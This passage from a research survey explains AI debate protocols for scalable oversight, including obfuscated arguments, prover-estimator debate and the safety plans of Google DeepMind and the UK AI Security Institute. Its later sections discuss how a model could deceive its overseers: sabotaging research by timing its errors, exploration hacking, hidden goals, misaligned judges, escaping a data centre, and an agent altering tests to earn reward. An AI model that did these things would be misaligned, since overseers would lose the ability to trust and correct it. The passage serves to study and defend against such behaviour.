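
| People who look at the tables answer "yes" to | "Yes" answers left after Bob replaces two | Result |
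|---|---|---|
| 7 tables | 5 | Alice wins |
| 6 tables | 4 | Alice wins |
| 5 tables | 3 | Alice loses |
| 4 tables | 2 | Alice loses |

With five "yes" answers, Alice would also lose if she argued the opposite, since only two answers support it. Irving's rules don't include an "uncertain" verdict, but developers could run the debate on both the claim and its opposite, and report the question as unresolved if Alice loses both times. This would lose some correct answers but protect against human error. An argument that needed all seven answers to be "yes" would never succeed, because Bob could defeat it by changing one.

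Unlike a majority vote, this protocol doesn't need people's mistakes to be independent. If everyone misreads the same two tables, the conclusion is still safe. But the protocol needs a meaningful definition of "2% of questions". If that means 2% of 10,000 questions that people might face, Bob can replace 200 answers, including all seven about the drug, and Alice can't win. A reader raised a similar problem in the discussion of the post. The answers relevant to any one claim may be such a tiny fraction of all possible answers that Bob can change them all.

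Error rates measured on everyday questions may also understate how often people err in debates, because trained debaters may steer towards the unusual questions that people get wrong. People could be right about 98% of everyday questions and still be wrong about most of the questions in debates. Developers can find out which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

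Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down, so *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests using cross-examination instead. Developers save a copy of Bob at the start and ask it whether to reject each answer, resetting it every time. They also test it on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. But the copy may have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how well the approach would work for debaters with limited computation.

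Wei Dai, another researcher, asked how anyone could choose ε when there are no correct answers to compare people's judgements with. One suggestion in reply was to estimate it by giving teams of experts more time on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The second method would set ε about as high as useful progress allows, which may still be too low for people's actual error rate.

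## Can new rules stop obfuscated arguments?

Even a judge who makes no mistakes can't help an honest debater who doesn't know where the opponent's error is. Barnes and Christiano found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater may be able to find the one false subclaim among 1,024. Since 2023, Irving and other theorists have proposed new rules and proved what each can achieve. The proofs cover arguments short enough to write out in full and arguments that still hold despite a few errors.

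### Writing out the whole argument

In 2020, a reader suggested to Barnes and Christiano that each debater write out a full argument for the opponent to check. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem based on a similar idea. They called their protocol doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

They treat human judgement as a black box that answers one yes-or-no question at a time. The task is a set of written instructions, some of which require these answers. In their example, a model reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The model has to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and combine the results of the rest. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement, so a person checking the whole review would have to answer a question about every study.

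In the simplest version of the debate, Alice writes down every step she takes, including her prediction of how a person would answer each question of judgement. The judge checks only the step that Bob disputes and asks a person at most one question.

If the instructions take T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computation. The number of human answers doesn't grow with T. Alice can't hide an error, because Bob can check everything she has written. If she writes 1,024 subclaims that are each simple enough to judge, he goes through them all and points to the false one.

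People don't all give the same answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which Alice predicts how likely each answer is. Suppose she says three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a study, and Bob disputes this. The judge then polls enough people to estimate the true share, and Alice wins if the estimate is close to three quarters.

Small errors in many such predictions could still add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that, for some number K, changing each human probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K². With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 would require millions of answers about the disputed step. A practical version might need far fewer, since theorists rarely choose constants for practical efficiency.

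The protocol's main restriction is that the debaters must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. But a model may have reached its conclusion by a much shorter route that people can't follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how to handle such cases, and named obfuscated arguments as the obstacle.

### Where the problem returns

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this obstacle by adding a second black box, which stands for what the AI systems know. This box answers some questions that people can't, but it sometimes answers "I don't know".

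Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that an AI system can judge, and each breaks down into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing it out in full would take a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write out the 1,000 top-level steps, Bob would choose one, and Alice would write out only the 1,000 steps beneath it, for a total of 2,000.

But Alice can choose steps for which the honest answer is "I don't know" and make up the answers, so that exactly one is wrong. Bob can't tell which one, so to be sure of finding the error he has to work through all one million steps, and he no longer saves any work.

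The 2024 post considers letting Bob test whether Alice is bluffing. When Alice claims to know which ranges contain no factor of a huge number, Bob can choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. Bob already knows the factors, so he can expose a false answer.

This works only if Bob can make problems with known solutions that Alice can't distinguish from the problem in the debate, which isn't always possible. In a proof-of-work puzzle, for example, the solver searches for an input that makes a scrambling function produce a certain kind of output, and the person setting the puzzle has no quicker way to find one. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the two problems were similarly difficult, that nobody knew how to define similar difficulty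 usefully, and that a different protocol with better properties was on its way.

### A round of prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) introduced prover-estimator debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, makes an argument, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of its subclaims is to be true. Alice then has to find a mistake in his probabilities, so Bob no longer has to find the error in her argument.

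Alice begins by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening payment, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gave to her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
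4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points. If she said "about right", she gains and loses nothing.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

In the last round, a person decides whether the current claim is true, and the players compare Bob's probability with that verdict. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor, ρ, each round.

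For example, suppose Bob gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and Alice says this is too low. She offers three pieces of evidence, any two of which would establish the claim. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being sound and treats them as independent. His own figures now imply a 97.2% chance that the claim is true, so on average Alice gains 0.272 times the stake for the round.

Code review works similarly. A reviewer often can't find the bug in a long program but can tell which parts are likely to contain one. Alice then has to supply enough tests that the program is probably correct even if Bob doubts each test a little.

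### The theorem and its stability condition

The main theorem has two parts. Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable in the sense defined below. If the argument has d levels of subclaims, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is. In the other direction, for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to

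(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work.

With ρ = 1.5 and three levels, an Alice who is always right can earn about 0.20, while one who is right half the time earns at most 0.10 plus the margin. Alice therefore earns more by being honest, provided Bob plays well. The second part of the theorem doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable, so a dishonest Alice can't avoid it by splitting the claim in a confusing way.

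Stability limits how much small errors about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Take any way of getting the subclaims wrong at random, including ways in which the errors coincide. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

An argument is ρ-stable if this is true of every split that the debate might reach.

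| What the conclusion needs | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| Any two of three subclaims, when all three are true | 1.5 |
| A majority of studies, when two thirds support it | 4 |
| All ten of ten subclaims, when all are true | 10 |

Stability and the rising stakes together protect an honest Alice. Suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability that is 20 points too low. To avoid contradicting himself in the next step, he has to understate the probabilities of the subclaims too. If the split is ρ-stable, at least one of those estimates must be off by 20/ρ points or more, and Alice chooses that subclaim. His error may shrink by a factor of ρ, but the stakes grow by the same factor. Eventually he gives an honest estimate or a person checks the claim, and he loses more than he gained by lying.

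The 2025 version instead defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones, which caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. The definition and theorem above come from the corrected version of July 2026.

### One error among 1,024 subclaims

Suppose both players know a claim is false, and Alice defends it by splitting it in two ten times, as in the 2020 example. Neither player can tell which part of a split is false.

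Bob gives the original claim a probability of 0%. He then says that exactly one of Alice's two subclaims is true, and that each is equally likely to be the true one. The original claim is true only if both subclaims are, so his new figures also imply 0%, and Alice gains nothing.

She chooses one of the subclaims, which Bob thinks is 50% likely to be true, and splits it into two parts. Both parts are true if the subclaim is true, and one is false if the subclaim is false. Bob therefore gives a 50% chance that both parts are true, a 25% chance that only the first is, and a 25% chance that only the second is. These figures are consistent with his earlier 50%, and they give each part a 75% chance of being true. He can continue in the same way to the end.

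| Splits so far | Bob's probability for the subclaim Alice chooses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

After ten splits, a person checks one of the 1,024 final subclaims. Bob has given it a probability of 1,023/1,024, which is exactly how often it will be true. If Alice says this probability is too low, she gains 1/1,024 of a point in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 of a point in the remaining one, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says the probability is too high. Under the older recursive debate rules, Bob would have lost nearly all of these debates because he had to point to the error.

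An honest Alice would have said that the original claim was false and collected the opening reward. But when a conclusion needs both of two subclaims, ρ = 2, so after ten splits this reward is only 1/2,048 of a point. The score in a single debate can vary by almost a whole point, so the difference in reward between lying and honesty would be hard to detect in training.

The protocol's advantage therefore depends on stability. In the older recursive debate, if each claim splits into q subclaims and Bob attacks one at random, developers need about q^d debates to expose an error d levels down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that prover-estimator debate needs a number proportional to ρ^d. If each claim splits into two subclaims that must both be true, ρ and q are both 2, and the new protocol offers no improvement. If each claim splits into three and any two are enough, ρ is 1.5, so ten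 levels would take on the order of 1.5¹⁰, or 58 debates, compared with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, under the older protocol.

Bob's probabilities were also easy to choose in this example because the error was equally likely to be anywhere. In general, the proof shows only that good probabilities exist. Its procedure starts by having Bob give equal odds to everything, then repeatedly looks for a way Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth and corrects them. A limited number of corrections is enough, but each one requires the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure on a question they needed debate to settle. Training would have to find a good Bob another way.

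The proof's upper bound on Bob's work is also very high. For an argument with three levels, three subclaims per split and ρ = 1.5, keeping Alice's error rate below 5% could take billions of calls to Alice's functions, even ignoring the bound's constant factor. A person could check all 27 final claims instead. The theorem is useful only for much larger arguments, unless Bob can do far better than the bound.

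### Honest arguments that lose

Alice may lose with a true argument if it isn't stable. Suppose a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, all ten are true, and developers have set ρ to 2. Bob gives each subclaim a 95% chance and says that at most one is false, which leaves the conclusion with a 50% chance. He has understated the conclusion's probability by 50 points but each subclaim's by only five. If he corrects himself in the next round, Alice wins five points at four times the opening stakes, which doesn't make up for the 50 points he denied her at the start.

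If developers set ρ to 10 instead, honest Alice would win, but the reward for honesty would be much smaller and the protocol would be no better than checking subclaims at random. Many mathematical proofs have this form, since one false step can ruin them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that arguments fall into two groups. In mathematics, where a whole argument may depend on one step, the rules could require Alice to supply proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. In science or law, where conclusions often rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, prover-estimator debate might work. They don't know how many questions fit this division. Some scientific conclusions also depend on a single calculation or assumption, but one that no machine can check.

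The 2025 version obtained stable arguments by taking majority votes among independent pieces of evidence, but a judge can't easily confirm that they are independent. According to *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed online note, if the errors in different pieces of evidence have a correlation of just 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. The corrected definition of stability allows errors to coincide, so the main theorem no longer needs independence, but an honest Alice still has to find an argument with a small ρ.

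### The objections of June 2025

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the original version in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and wrote that it didn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In the discussion below the post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had published in 2020.

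Jacob Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute, asked why. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as how to recognise good arguments. A judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated avoids being fooled, but also rejects honest arguments that look the same. Prover-estimator debate improves on this by accepting honest arguments that are stable. It still rejects an honest argument that is large and fragile, even if the debaters could easily have found any flaw in it. Barnes wanted a protocol that could recognise such arguments.

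She had some hope that the problem was rare. It may be hard to build obfuscated arguments for most false claims, and debaters may usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. The people in her experiments might have won more often if they had used several independent lines of evidence. But she thought there were clear exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing a translation.

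Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example with 1,024 subclaims, she could choose the false part at every split, then say that Bob's 99.9% is too high. She would win almost a full point, far more than she would get by being honest. Irving replied that the protocol assumes both players have the same knowledge and similar computation, as they would if they were copies of one model and Bob could see Alice's reasoning. The guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger model.

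Charlie Steiner raised the problem of human bias, such as a tendency to doubt any claim with negative wording. Alice could choose subclaims for which people's biased answers contradict one another, and Bob would then have to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving agreed that this was a serious problem. Debate is a quicker way to reach the verdict people would reach by examining everything, so it can't correct that verdict if it would be wrong. Rules that tolerate some human errors might help.

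Irving also agreed with Barnes that experiments were needed. He thought most studies since 2020 had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained human judges who spend a long time on each debate, and a requirement that they reach the right answer very reliably instead of just beating a baseline.

### Checking an argument without an opponent

If an argument can hold despite some errors, people may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They designed protocols in which a single model proves to a person that it has carried out a set of instructions correctly.

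The main assumption is that changing a small share, ε, of the human answers wouldn't change the result. The model commits to its answers before it learns which ones the person will check, so it can't adjust them afterwards. The most efficient version for this case needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε, and its proof assumes that the model has limited computation. This approach develops Barnes and Christiano's point that random checks can be enough for a robust argument.

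Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, without some assumption of this kind, no protocol with a single model works for every set of instructions. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the person has to check them all. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob finds the wrong answer, so the person doesn't have to check every answer.

However, the single model still has to carry out the whole human-checkable procedure, as Alice does in doubly-efficient debate. Only prover-estimator debate is meant for arguments too long to carry out in full, and it requires those arguments to be stable. None of these protocols can efficiently verify an argument that is too long to write out and fails if any one step is false.

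### Training language models on the protocol

Even where the theorem applies, developers have to train models to play well. The plan in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* needs a solution to obfuscated arguments that works in training as well as in theory. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate.

Guan and Hou used stories and multiple-choice questions from QuALITY. The prover claimed that an answer was right, split the claim into subclaims and chose one to continue with, while the estimator gave each subclaim a probability. The players began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, and trained separately. Guan and Hou also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

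The estimator's reward was −(y − p)², where p is its probability for a subclaim and y is 1 if the judge model called the subclaim true and 0 if not. The prover's reward encouraged it to find subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and to reach the correct answer. Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, because the theory assumes that Bob has time to adapt to each change in Alice's strategy.

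Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. The larger models did no better, although the 8-billion-parameter model trained for four days.

A debate from the 3-billion-parameter run shows how basic the difficulties were. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it had access to the whole story.

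Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the failure was structural, meaning that training by small adjustments doesn't reliably find the strategies that are best in theory. They also write that the players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much. The models may have been too small to split a claim sensibly or judge a subclaim about a long story, and the judge models' verdicts were also noisy.

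The experiment also tested the protocol only indirectly. In the theoretical game, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and a person checks only the last claim. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on verdicts for individual subclaims, which should have made its task easier. It still didn't learn, most likely because the models were weak and the training signal was unreliable. It remains unknown whether the protocol's own rewards can train a capable model.

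Guan and Hou acknowledge that their debates were too short to include the long chains of subclaims in which obfuscation arises, and that they didn't test for hidden flaws. They recommend first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. They would give the prover arguments with a hidden error only after both players can learn together.

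## Debate in the safety plans of Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

Two organisations have given debate a central place in their plans for supervising advanced AI, although it isn't yet clear that developers can train capable models on the newer protocols. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, wants debate to supply accurate rewards for systems that people can't supervise unaided. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has worked out what else would have to be true before anyone could say that a model trained through debate is safe.

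### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

In August 2024, the company's safety researchers summarised their recent work in *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. One of the team's three main bets was what it calls amplified oversight. The aim is to judge each action an AI system takes about as well as a person could if they understood all the system's reasons for taking it. This is close to what other researchers call scalable oversight, but it doesn't include finding efficient ways to supervise huge numbers of actions.

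All the work the team described under this heading was on debate. In theory, a judge who can't see a text should do nearly as well after a debate as a judge who has read it, but in the company's 2024 tests the judges who couldn't see the text did significantly worse. The researchers thought the debaters argued well and the models judging them were the weak point. They planned to train the judges first and the debaters afterwards, but when the company trained debaters on mathematics problems in 2026, it left the judge unchanged.

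In the online discussion of the summary, a reader asked what happens when a judge lacks the ideas needed to follow an argument. Suppose an inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You know such machines are impossible, but your boss has never heard of conservation of energy and can see that the box works. A member of the team replied that you could split your claim into smaller ones, for example that scientists have tested the principle many times and that the results support it. The inventor then has to dispute one of these, and your boss has to settle only that dispute.

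This works because your boss trusts scientists, but there may be no trusted authority who can vouch for what a superhuman system has worked out. The team member thought a longer debate could probably do without such authorities, but found it hard to say what that debate would look like. The team member also hoped to keep the gap between debaters and judge fairly small, so that a judge could understand any idea given enough time and explanation. The reader doubted this, because people often fail to understand one another's arguments across much smaller gaps.

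In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's wider safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Among the methods of amplified oversight, they intended to focus most on debate. In their example, one AI system writes a contract several thousand pages long, and a second points out a few lines for a lawyer to check.

Shah and colleagues chose debate partly because researchers can study some problems theoretically before superhuman systems exist and test others now with language models. They compared it with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers try to make a stronger model learn the right behaviour despite errors in a weak supervisor's labels. They were more hopeful about improving the labels than about controlling what a model learns from bad ones.

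### What Google DeepMind leaves to other methods

Shah and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can produce a model with the wrong aims. In specification gaming, the reward is flawed and the model learns to exploit it. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns an aim that fits the training examples but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. They expect amplified oversight to help only with specification gaming.

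Suppose developers train a model to write financial reports, and an auditor checks every one. The model could learn to be accurate always, or only when an auditor will check. Both aims earn the same reward in training, so even a perfect judge couldn't favour one over the other. The 2024 summary had already said that, for this reason, even flawless amplified oversight might not be enough.

The plan therefore includes what Shah and colleagues call robust training, in which developers look for unusual inputs that make the model misbehave and train it on those too. It also includes defences that assume the model is already misaligned. Developers would limit what the model can access and monitor it as they would an employee they didn't trust. A monitor that uses little compute would read everything the model does and pass suspicious cases to a more intensive check, which might be a debate.

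Even with debate, careful oversight would take too many resources to apply to every action. Shah and colleagues propose having AI judges that use fewer resources do most of the oversight, with each generation of models judging the next. A misaligned judge might ignore bad behaviour on purpose, but to protect a misbehaving model, it would have to do so almost every time. If a judge independently let each bad action pass with probability one half, the chance of ten bad actions all going unnoticed would be 1 in 1,024. Developers could also test judges on invented examples of bad behaviour.

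Shah and colleagues call their whole plan a research agenda, not a solution, and they accept that debate has unsolved problems. Models may act on patterns that they have learned from data but can't put into an argument, and people may be biased even about simple questions. A person who gets too much help may also start to agree with whatever the AI suggests, which would leave little point in having a person judge. Good tests are also hard to find. If a task is too easy, ordinary human feedback already works, and if it is too hard, current models can't debate it well enough for training to begin.

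### The UK institute's agenda

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its research agenda in May 2025. The team believes that no known technical method can be relied on to keep systems beyond AGI safe, so it writes safety cases for systems that don't exist yet. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and writing one early shows which premises have no support. The team can then turn each gap into a problem for specialists, such as mathematicians or economists, who may never have worked on AI safety.

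The team decided to begin with honesty. Many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deceiving people, and an honest system could tell people whether a plan was dangerous. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general. The safety case on debate defines it as giving correct answers.

In a talk the month before, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) said the team was looking for what it calls an asymptotic guarantee. This combines a proof that a model will be honest if training goes far enough with evidence that the actual training did go far enough. It falls between testing alone, which can't cover every situation, and a complete mathematical proof that a model never misbehaves, which seems too hard.

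Pfau used debate as his example, but said that most of the same gaps would remain if another oversight method replaced it. The institute's commitment to debate is therefore looser than Google DeepMind's. One reader who didn't expect debate to work still welcomed the agenda because many of its problems would be worth solving anyway, and Irving agreed that this was important. The team wrote in the agenda that, because of obfuscated arguments, theory predicts that training on existing debate protocols will not produce approximately honest models.

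### A safety case for an AI researcher

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, applies this method to an imaginary AI company. The company has a model that is slightly better than people at AI research and uses two copies of it. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, and after about 12 hours of work it returns something like a research paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks to produce. The company then resets the data centre.

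Buhl and colleagues examine the danger that the second copy sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. Their argument against this depends on five main premises.

| Premise | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People, and any model that imitates their judgements, are right often enough | Assumed. Tests on people show gains from debate but also many wrong verdicts |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | Proved in theory for stable arguments. Assumed for real questions and trained models |
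| The debaters have explored enough strategies in training to find the best ones | Assumed |
| Continued training keeps the model's error rate low in use | Proved for idealised learners. Assumed for real models |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | Assumed. It depends on how the company uses the model |

If the first three premises are true, a model should be honest in almost all cases by the end of training. The fourth premise is that it stays this honest in use, and the fifth is that the remaining errors don't matter too much.

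Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest premises to establish. They worry mainly about biases that many people share. Researchers can check people's verdicts against known answers in mathematics, but people who judge mathematical claims well may be worse at judging research plans. If a model stands in for the human judges, developers also have to show that it imitates them faithfully. The human experiments of 2025 and 2026 don't settle whether human input would be good enough, because participants gave verdicts on whole questions. Under the institute's plan, people would judge only the small claims at the end of a debate, which should be easier.

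For the premise about obfuscated arguments, the sketch compares debate with an impractical, imaginary procedure that would produce every possible argument and counterargument and ask a person to judge every branch. Debate follows only one branch but should reach the same verdict. Obfuscated arguments prevent this because they contain an error that the full procedure would find but the debaters can't. The institute relies on prover-estimator debate to address this problem.

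But the full procedure might be wrong. An experienced researcher may know that an approach is unpromising without being able to prove it. A dishonest debater could also use a word in different senses in different branches, and people who see only the ends of the branches wouldn't notice. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two.

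Buhl and colleagues say that when an argument isn't stable, their protocol returns no answer instead of a false one. The model would then be safe but useless for that question. If most research questions lacked stable arguments, the company would have little reason to use debate.

The premise about exploration could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain behaviours during training so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable safeguard against this a major gap in their argument. Even if the debaters don't do this, training might stop improving them before they find the best strategy.

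### Training that continues in use

An early objection to debate was that a model might argue honestly in training because honest arguments win, then pursue other goals once people rely on it. The institute's reply is to keep training the model while it is in use. The imaginary company holds a further debate on every answer and action, and regularly retrains the model with the same rewards as before. A model with hidden goals therefore can't wait for training to end. If it acts on those goals and a debate exposes it, the next update makes that behaviour less likely.

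This reply relies on limiting how often the model can act on bad goals, and doesn't show that its goals are good. The limit holds only if the judge recognises the bad behaviour and the model hasn't avoided exploring better strategies. The company also corrects an error only after the model has made it.

A result from learning theory shows how much damage could happen in the meantime. Suppose one bad decision can do at most D units of damage, and the company retrains the model after every k decisions. With an ideal learner and perfect rewards, the total loss over T decisions grows no faster than

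D × k × √T.

After a hundred times as many decisions, the limit on the total loss is only ten times as high, so the limit on the average loss per decision has fallen to a tenth. But debate won't give perfect rewards. If it leaves the model making errors in a share ε of cases, these can add a further loss proportional to

D × ε × T.

Longer training doesn't reduce the average loss from these errors. The company can reduce it only by making debate more accurate or by limiting the harm any single decision can do.

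Continued training also loses an advantage of the 2018 proposal, which needed debates only during training. Google DeepMind's researchers intend to keep that advantage, so the institute's reply wouldn't protect their users, though they suggest that developers could sometimes run the full debate while a system is in use to catch bad behaviour. Their other answers to the objection are robust training, monitoring and limited access, none of which depends on debate.

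### Where a few errors are tolerable

The imaginary company can accept some errors because sabotaging a piece of research should take many bad actions. Suppose sabotage requires at least 20 bad actions, and the model takes 1,000 actions in a 12-hour run with an error rate of 0.5%. It will make five errors per run on average. If the errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million will have 20 or more.

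A model that wanted to sabotage the research wouldn't spread its errors so evenly. It could make none in three quarters of its runs and 20 in each of the others, with the same average of five. Resetting the data centre wouldn't prevent this, because the model could decide at random at the start of each run, without remembering earlier ones. The company would therefore need a limit on the errors in any single run, which a low average doesn't provide. UK AISI acknowledges the general problem in its agenda, where it describes the worst case as a model that can choose when to fail.

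Buhl and colleagues add a further check, in which the company holds several debates about whether a finished paper contains false claims before anyone uses it, and rejects the paper if it fails any of them. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false claim, the chance of three debates all missing it would be 0.1%. But if the judge can't recognise the flaw at all, every debate will miss it. The model might also mislead people without saying anything false. Pfau gave the example of a model whose answers are all reasonable but which never mentions one promising line of research.

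Some errors are too serious for this approach. A model trying to copy itself out of the data centre would need to succeed only once, and retraining the original afterwards wouldn't bring the copy back. Buhl and colleagues say their last two premises fail in such high-stakes settings. They have some hope of holding debates about an action before the model takes it, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. They also think the low-stakes case is useful on its own, because early systems under tight restrictions might do the research needed to make later ones safe.

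*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system once developers have built it. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which its authors wrote to guide research long before anyone could build the system. But they did start from a training method instead of a list of hazards, and they worked through only one of the three hazards they identified. They left out the model hiding malicious code in its results and the model escaping from the data centre.

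Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their argument would justify using a system now. They conclude that it "is not strong with current techniques".

### The position in 2026

The institute also funds outside research on gaps like these. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that began with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had spent on technical projects the year before. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications and awarded grants to 60 projects.

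The fund covers much more than debate. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites any work on designing AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, or on stopping systems that do. Of the three projects described in UK AISI's announcement, the closest to debate is Scientist AI, from a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One part of that system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. The other two projects apply the economics of incentives to AI and try to make the results of training more predictable.

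In February the institute planned to open a second round of applications that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. This may slow outside work on the gaps, but it isn't evidence that the institute has lost interest in debate. Hilton (2025) already described scalable oversight as an initial focus when he introduced the institute's posts on debate in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, and Irving was still publishing on debate in 2026.

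Google DeepMind has moved from testing debate with untrained models to training models to debate. Kenton and colleagues call their 2026 results on mathematics problems a positive update on debate's feasibility, though they had to limit the length of critiques. They say in their post about the experiment that they plan to continue, particularly with tasks that have no clear right answer.

The post also gives people a smaller role in debate than the 2025 plan did. Shah and colleagues described a person judging the flaws that AI systems point out, though they left open how much of this work people might delegate. Kenton and colleagues expect today's models to supply the rewards for training the next generation. One attempt at a long task may run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and nobody could read it quickly enough to give a reward. People would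 instead write the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the rules. The premise about good human input would then depend mainly on how well model judges apply the rules and whether the audits catch their mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues worry that a coding agent rewarded in training for changing the tests its program is supposed to pass may learn to cheat in other situations too. If the critic exposes the change, the agent gets no reward and is less likely to develop the habit. They consider this a more important use of debate than training models on exercises designed to teach honesty.

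The work is still experimental, and the post contains no report that Google DeepMind has used debate to train any model it has released.
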